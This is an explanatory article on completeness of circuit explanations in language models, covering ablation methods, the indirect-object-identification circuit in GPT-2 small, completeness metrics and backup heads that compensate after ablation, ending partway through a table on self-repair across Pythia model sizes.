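# Completeness of circuit explanations in large language models

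## What a circuit is and what it means for one to be complete

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts as well as its answers. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Completeness is hard to check, mainly because networks often contain several parts that do the same job. A researcher who finds one of these parts has a working explanation and no obvious reason to look for the others.

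Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out most of the vocabulary. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They proposed a circuit of 26 components for this task and a set of tests for judging circuits. Many later researchers use those tests or dispute them.

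### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this list as the residual stream, a shared channel that every layer takes its input from and adds its result to. The stream is just the sum of the token's initial list and whatever the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. At the end, a final matrix turns the sum into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next.

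Attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time, both add their outputs to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Because all these components add to the same sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still there in layer 11 unless something has cancelled it, so any component can directly influence any later one.

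A model can be represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and the possible influences between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph, consisting of some of the nodes and the edges between them. The full graph is dense. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m, a fairly small model, using nodes no finer than heads and MLPs. Researchers can also use finer nodes. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs each, but hundreds of thousands of nodes when every MLP neuron counts separately.

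So a circuit can only be complete relative to some choice of nodes. Wang and colleagues, for instance, left the MLPs intact in their main experiments, and their 26 components are all attention heads, so their test results apply only to heads. In early trials, they had found that the model could not do the task with every MLP after the first layer switched off, but they put off studying the MLPs more closely.

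### Switching parts off

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, or "knocking it out", which means running the model with the component's output replaced by something uninformative. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, which zero ablation also removes. They settled on mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the fact that a name stands at a given position but removed the information about which name was repeated.

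Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produces on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats Lawrence Chan and colleagues' argument for this method, which is that zeros and averages both push the model too far from any state it could actually be in. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue instead that averages and resampled outputs often still carry traces of the original input, so only zeros remove a component entirely.

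Both objections seem fair. A circuit's score depends on what replaces the activations outside it, so the score means little unless that choice is known. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reran the test of the GPT-2 circuit with resample ablation and got systematically lower scores than with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for a Python docstring task that were all originally evaluated with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two of them, in different models, dropped to 0.00, while the accuracy of one in a third model was still 0.92.

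Resample ablation is one half of a more general technique, activation patching, which inserts activations (internal values) from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Noising runs the clean prompt but replaces some of its activations with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the replaced parts were necessary for that answer. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with some activations from the clean one. If the model then answers "Rome", those parts were sufficient to restore the answer.

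Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who noises heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the answer, so the researcher would find both by denoising instead.

Patching in either direction can also leave a circuit incomplete, because it can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country someone leads. Patching will find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

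### Direct and total effect

An ablated component can affect the answer by more than one route. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take definitions from the theory of causation to separate them. Write Y for the output, Z for the component, z for its normal value and z′ for the replacement. M here stands for all the other components, and m for their values in the intact run. Then:

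- total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z), with everything after Z free to change in response;
- direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z), with everything else frozen.

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the direct effect. It changes the head's output along chosen paths and leaves its other paths unchanged.

The total effect of ablating a component is often smaller than its direct effect, even though breaking the component should also hurt whatever depends on it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with a head whose direct effect adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components change their behaviour and make up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair.

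*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the extreme case to a standard example from the study of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so removing her throw makes no difference to the bottle. If Billy's rock is held fixed as a miss, her throw does make a difference. A search that ranks components by total effect alone can overlook a component in Suzy's position, and a search that stops once it has found that component will overlook the backup in Billy's.

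### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues turned these worries into three criteria. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the circuit's performance. They measure performance as the average logit difference when the model runs with every node outside C ablated. The logit difference is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". For the intact GPT-2 small, F(M) is 3.56, and a logit difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

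*Faithfulness* asks that the circuit alone do about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

A circuit is *complete* if it and the full model still behave alike after we remove the same nodes from both. For any set K of nodes in the circuit C, let C \ K be the circuit without those nodes and M \ K the model without them. The incompleteness score is |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, where F measures performance on the task, and it should be small for every possible K. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same nodes should affect both equally.

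*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For every node v in C, there should be some set K, not including v, such that once K is removed, also removing v makes a large difference to the circuit's performance. The example below shows why the definition needs K.

### Two paths and an OR

Wang and colleagues explain completeness with a toy model that has two identical paths. In a version with numbers, path 1 is head A1 feeding head B1, and path 2 is head A2 feeding head B2. Each path works only if both its heads do. The paths combine as an OR, so the logit difference is 4 if one or both paths work and 0 if neither does.

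A researcher finds path 1 and declares it the circuit. Path 1 gives 4 when run alone, the same as the full model, so the circuit is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half the mechanism.

Let K be path 1. The circuit without K is empty and scores 0, while the model without K still has path 2 and scores 4. The incompleteness score is the difference, 4, which is as large as the behaviour itself.

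| Proposed circuit | Removed set K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 only | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Path 1 only | path 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both paths | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both paths | path 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both paths | both paths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The faithfulness test misses the second path because the two paths are joined by an OR. If each path had instead added 2 to the result, path 1 alone would have scored 2 against the model's 4, and the test would have caught the omission. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incompleteness largely to ORs for this reason. They add that anyone who also wants a small circuit has a reason to drop the second path, since it adds nodes without improving faithfulness.

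The example also explains the unusual definition of minimality. In the circuit with both paths, ablating A1 doesn't change the score, because path 2 still works. A check that ablated each component alone would therefore reject A1, and likewise A2. But once path 2 is removed, ablating A1 lowers the score from 4 to 0, so A1 belongs in the circuit.

The removal test exposes the missing path with less work. It involves ablating the whole circuit inside the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Here the model without path 1 still scores 4, so the behaviour remains.

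Faithfulness and the removal test are the two extreme cases of the incompleteness score. The score is the faithfulness gap when K is empty, and when K is the whole circuit it is the removal test, which compares the model minus the circuit with a model in which everything is ablated. Wang and colleagues' definition also covers every K in between, which is impractical to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. They had to sample, so they tested some random sets, some sets made up of all the heads with one function, and some that a greedy search built node by node to make the score as bad as possible. Yu and colleagues regard such sampling as unreliable and use the removal test instead, as do Chen and colleagues.

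### What depends on completeness

If a circuit is faithful, its components can produce the behaviour. That is enough for some purposes, but most of what people hope to do with circuits requires the stronger claim that nothing else is involved.

Knowing only part of a circuit can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose that in the toy model path 1 handles only people's names, while path 2 handles names and places. The two paths look identical on prompts about people, but someone who knows only path 1 will predict that the model fails on prompts about places, when in fact it succeeds. Tests on prompts about people could not have revealed this error, because patching experiments only support conclusions about the kind of prompt they used.

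Or take editing. An engineer who wants to get rid of the behaviour disables path 1, and the behaviour carries on through path 2.

Ruling something out is the most demanding use of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope that circuits may reveal reasoning steps that a model does not state in its output, which would help people oversee it. A faithful circuit can show that such a step exists, but to show that there is none, we must know that the circuit includes everything that contributed to the output. A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still miss half of what contributed.

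### Several measures under one name

Researchers measure different things when they report a circuit's completeness. Some still use the incompleteness score, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does for GPT-2 small. Others report a removal test, but on different scales. Arora and colleagues report the performance left after the circuit is removed as a share of the intact model's performance, with the fully ablated model as the zero point. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) divides the probability of the right token after removal by its probability before. On both scales, lower "completeness" is better, and a perfect circuit scores 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their version "kill" and reverse the scale, so a perfect circuit scores 1. Path 1 in the toy model would get the worst score under either convention, 1 on Arora and colleagues' formula and 0 on kill.

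"Completeness" has other senses too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' criteria and also tests whether a circuit works on prompts that were not used to select it. Arora and colleagues also use the term to mean that the total of the importance scores stays the same from layer to layer.

Passing a removal test also doesn't necessarily show that a circuit is specific to one task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the behaviour may vanish because the circuit contains general-purpose parts that many tasks need. Li and Subramani found something similar for circuits made of heads and MLPs, where ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. More than one circuit for the same task can also pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues tuned their search with circuits that all brought accuracy down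 to 0% when removed, but repeated searches at the same settings returned different sets of edges that worked equally well.

The measures can contradict each other, even in the toy model. Suppose the proposed circuit contains A1, B1 and A2 but not B2. Alone it scores 4, because path 1 is intact, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing it from the model leaves only B2, which can do nothing without A2, so the score falls to 0 and the circuit also passes the removal test perfectly. Now let K be A1 alone. The circuit without A1 scores 0, while the model without A1 still has all of path 2 and scores 4, so the incompleteness score is the worst possible.

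## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification is a sentence-completion task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

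A simple procedure would be enough to identify the indirect object: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this procedure. A head at one position in the sentence attends to earlier positions by giving each a weight and copying information from it in proportion to that weight. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

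| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", pick up this signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
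| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At "to", take over when the Name Movers are gone |

The circuit includes each head only at the position where it plays its role, so head 3.0 is included only at the second "John". The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and positions.

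### Tracing back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards. They looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. At each stage they used path patching. Measuring the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits, for instance, takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run a copy of the prompt with three unrelated names in it, and store those outputs too.
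3. Run the original prompt again, but force every head to repeat its output from run 1, except 9.9, which gets its output from run 2. Store what arrives at the end of the residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert what run 3 stored, and see how far the logit difference has moved.

Since the other heads are held fixed in run 3, the change to head 9.9 reaches the end of the model only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The same method can measure one head's effect on another. In that case, run 3 stores the second head's input, and run 4 computes everything after that head normally. The published effects are averages over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

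Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Mover Heads, lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads give the right name 0.59 of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of each name and computed what a head would output if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these two heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is wrong.

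An attention head compares a query, which it computes at its own position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies values from the positions that match best. To find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues traced only the queries. They reasoned that the keys at "Mary" probably held little information about the task, since "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. They found four heads that strongly affected the queries. Patching these heads made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so they named them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

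These four heads pass on two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurs. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts in which one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N. P is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it is reversed. N is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore had a larger effect than the name signal. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favors the right one.

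The position signal comes from heads at the second "John". Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction Heads find it indirectly by attending to "went", where the Previous Token Heads have recorded that "John" came just before. When Wang and colleagues gave both groups a wrong position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-Inhibition Heads. There is less evidence for this early part of the circuit than for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks for lack of time and did not work out how the heads compute the position signal.

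### The heads that appeared after a knockout

Nearly every class contained several heads doing the same thing, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any others. When they knocked out all three Name Movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that heads with only a slight effect before had become the main contributors. The Negative Name Movers now did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, helped. The researchers gave the name Backup Name Movers to the eight new contributors that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like ordinary Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come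 from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this.

Wang and colleagues included these heads in the circuit, though it is debatable whether heads that do so little in the intact model belong there. Their original search could not have identified the heads as backups, because they take over only when another part of the model is disabled.

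### How the circuit scored

The circuit's 26 heads have a logit difference of 3.10 when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. The whole model has a logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit falls short by 0.46, or 13%.

A full test of completeness would cover all 2^26 subsets K of the circuit's heads. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets found by a greedy search. Removing a whole class should expose any heads outside the circuit that can substitute for it. The greedy search starts with an empty K, then repeatedly draws ten random heads from the circuit and adds one of them to K. According to the main text, it adds the head that most increases the incompleteness score, but the pseudocode in the appendix picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score. The sets it found are valid evidence under either rule, since one K with a high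 incompleteness score is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete.

Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads both suggested that the circuit was complete, and Wang and colleagues describe the incompleteness scores as small. That description seems generous for the Name Movers. If removing these three heads lowers the model's score by 5%, the model still scores about 3.4, but the circuit without them scores 2.11 in the paper's minimality data. This suggests a gap of about 1.3, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

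The greedy search showed that the circuit is incomplete. It found subsets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The paper lists four of these subsets, each containing four to seven heads from several classes. Wang and colleagues could not interpret them and left them for future work. All four contain at least one Previous Token Head and at least one Induction Head, which may mean that the model has other ways of detecting a repeated name, though four subsets are limited evidence. Later work does not always include such a search. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) scores circuits for the same task by removing only whole classes, the kind of test that the 26 heads had passed.

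The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, Wang and colleagues found some K for which removing the head as well changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The size of the effect varies widely across heads. With the other two Duplicate Token Heads gone, removing head 0.1 lowers the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the largest drop they found was from 0.45 to 0.41.

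They also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and the less clear-cut Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. It is more faithful than the full circuit, falling only 0.1 short of the model, probably because its omissions partly cancel out. The Negative Name Movers lower the score a lot (without them, the full circuit scores 4.07), while the backups raise it. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, since this affected the circuit much more than the model. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have wrongly chosen the naive circuit. But under greedy search, the hardest test, both circuits scored similarly badly, so the full circuit's 13 extra heads brought no clear improvement there.

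The explanation led to a correct prediction, whether or not it is complete. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating John's name instead did not cause this increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

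They also took an early look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) later found all the components of the original circuit in GPT-2 medium, but the single active negative head behaves differently. It attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of that name, which helps the model answer correctly. This head had the largest effect of any on the logit difference.

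### What the 87% depends on

The circuit's 87% share of the model's logit difference depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues described a circuit with specific edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that when everything except those edges is ablated, which matches the hypothesis better, the median score is well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating heads at every position, rather than only where the circuit leaves them out, lowers the score. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Yu and colleagues, who insist on zero ablation, found that well-known circuits of this kind performed at near-random levels when run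 alone.

Scores also vary widely around the average from prompt to prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were consistently higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary went...") than when it came second, as in the standard example. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most. They found that this circuit failed most badly when the object was a romantic one, such as a kiss or a necklace. The three-step procedure does not depend on what John gives to Mary, so the model must be using information that the circuit leaves out.

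### Problems with the measure itself

In a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván argued that the incompleteness score used so far does not measure what its name suggests. Because the score includes faithfulness as a special case, any unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete. The score tests only the effect of removing parts of a circuit, although one might expect it mainly to test whether adding a part would help. Sometimes deleting a node from a circuit that counts as incomplete makes it complete.

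Their example of this has three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly by itself, and the other two output constants, −1 and +1. The model adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel and the answer is right. Ablated nodes output zero, and a circuit scores 1 if its sum is right and 0 if not.

| Circuit | Its sum | Score alone | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 (the whole model) | A | 1 | yes | yes |
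| A, +1 | A + 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| A, −1 | A − 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| A | A | 1 | yes | yes |

The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, because it scores 0 and the model scores 1. Deleting +1 leaves {A}, which is complete. The whole model counts as minimal, because removing either constant alone makes the answer wrong, even though removing both changes nothing. If we merge the two constants into one node, the model is no longer minimal, because removing that node changes nothing. So whether a circuit is minimal can depend on how finely we divide the model.

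Niels and Iván add that dividing it more finely can also have the reverse effect. They insert a node that adds the two constants before the final sum, and claim that this node fails the minimality test. However, it passes under Wang and colleagues' definition. If K is the −1 node, the circuit without K gets the wrong answer, and removing the new node as well makes the answer right again, so the new node makes the largest possible difference.

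The example depends on zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would replace each constant with its own average, which is the same constant, so {A, +1} would score 1 and the problem would disappear. But two nodes whose outputs vary from prompt to prompt and always cancel would cause the same problem under mean ablation, and GPT-2 small has heads that partly cancel in this way. In the minimality data, deleting the Negative Name Mover 10.7 raises the circuit's score from 3.10 to 3.27, closer to the model's 3.56, even though 10.7 has one of the strongest direct effects of any head in the model. Anyone who judged the circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore discard a head that the model clearly uses.

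The objection about deleting nodes is a weaker criticism of the incompleteness score than it first seems. After the same K is removed from both the circuit and the model, they differ only in the nodes outside the circuit, so any difference in their scores must come from those nodes. This is also true of {A, +1}, which lacks the −1 node that the model uses to cancel +1. Adding −1 would repair the circuit just as well as deleting +1. The score correctly indicates that something is missing, but it does not identify what is missing or whether to add a node or delete one.

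The greedy result is therefore still valid. Its gap of 3.09 is far larger than the circuit's original faithfulness gap of 0.46, so parts of GPT-2 small outside the 26 heads can affect this task a great deal. The low scores for random subsets and whole classes are much weaker evidence, because they show only that those particular removals revealed no incompleteness. The minimality test is less reliable, since every head can pass it even when a whole group of heads is useless. Niels and Iván recommend testing every subset of nodes for minimality as well as single nodes, which would again mean checking 67 million subsets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still describes completeness as the closest proxy for how differently a circuit and a model compute, but calls it computationally intractable.

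### Adding heads back

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether adding components to the circuit would help, using the model's mistakes as a guide. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on just under 1% of prompts, so its mistakes hardly affect an average logit difference. A circuit that contains everything the model uses should make the same mistakes. On a test set of 26,000 prompts, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 14.2% of the 225 it got wrong. The circuit gave the right answer on the other 85.8%.

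Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes in a larger sample with correct answers that were equally close, and the difference in agreement remained. They did this because mistakes may be close calls, which any small discrepancy could reverse.

They then searched all 144 heads, at many positions in the sentence, for additions that would reproduce more of the mistakes while preserving the correct answers. Adding 63 pairs of heads and positions raised agreement on the mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on the mistakes. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name, with the same loss of agreement on correct answers, reached 20.4%. The improvement from the 63 additions was smaller under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%. The expanded circuit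 is more than three times as large as the original and still misses a quarter of the mistakes.

The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with the information for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. This dependence on the object fits the earlier trouble with kisses and necklaces, although Zhang and colleagues could not say which aspect of the object matters.

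Five heads in the first layer, acting at the position of the right name, were another source of the mistakes. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit, but only at the second mention of the subject. Together with later MLPs, the five heads change the keys that the Name Movers use to find the right name. Patching those keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. Wang and colleagues had not traced these keys, because they expected them to hold little information about the task.

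## Backup components that act only when others are removed

When Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, other heads made up for almost all of the lost performance. This kind of self-repair causes any search that ablates one component at a time to miss the backup and underestimate the importance of the component that the backup replaces.

Niels and Iván give a minimal example with three nodes. A task has two halves. Node A does one half, and either B1 or B2 can do the other. While B1 works, it inhibits B2, so B2 does nothing. The model scores 1 for the whole task and 0.5 for either half. Ablating each node in turn gives these results:

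1. Without A, the score falls to 0.5, so A clearly matters.
2. Without B2, the score stays at 1, because B2 was inactive anyway.
3. Without B1, the score also stays at 1. Nothing inhibits B2 any more, so it takes over.

The search therefore keeps only A and misses half the mechanism. In the earlier toy model with two identical paths, both paths were always active, so a researcher who recorded their outputs would have seen the second one working. B2 acts only when B1 is removed, so recording outputs in the intact model would not reveal its role.

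### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and cut each one off before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every prompt, they did the following:

1. They ran the model normally and calculated how much each attention layer and each MLP directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer.
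2. They resample-ablated one layer, using its outputs on 15 other prompts in turn.
3. They recalculated the direct effects of all the later layers and added up the changes.

At most layers, an ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done.

Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer had a much larger effect than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less, which compensated for the loss without any new component becoming active.

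In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect removed by an ablation explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers restored. Almost all of the response to ablations at that layer came from the MLPs, but attention contributed more after ablations in earlier layers.

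The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause that Wang and colleagues guessed it was. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it, but they call this conjecture. They ablated whole layers, each with many heads, so their results do not identify individual backups.

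### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time, using ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, instead of prompts written for one task. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, most of them on a million tokens. Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair.

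The repair was imperfect and noisy. On average, ablating a head still lowered the logit of the right token. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

They find it somewhat reassuring for circuit research that self-repair is imperfect. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a search will usually find them even if self-repair hides part of their effect. This seems right for primary components, apart from borderline cases. But the reasoning doesn't apply to backups, whose effect in the intact model may be close to zero.

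Part of the repair came from a source that Rushing and Nanda had not expected. Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its size. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the factor before the ablation, S′ the factor after it, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no other components after it:

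change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The first term offsets more than half of the second, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output.

S/S′ was usually above 1. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme percentages for individual tokens at 0 and 100. This share of self-repair does not imply that a circuit is missing a component, since no head or MLP is responsible for it.

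Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons often produced much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 MLP neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A list of backup neurons compiled from one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

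Rushing and Nanda propose, more speculatively, that each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first of them would do it and leave a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. The Backup Name Movers fit this account. They began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, and they also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated.

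### Repair in larger models

McGrath and colleagues studied only one model, so their results do not show how self-repair changes with model size. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair at every model size they tested, but the amount varied so much between heads that they drew no conclusion about a trend.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on indirect object identification. In each model, they ablated heads acting as Name Movers until the loss of direct effect was about 0.8 logits, then measured how far the logit difference actually fell. They repeated this with the backup heads frozen at their normal outputs so they could not respond to the ablation. Finally, they also froze two copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict.

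| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
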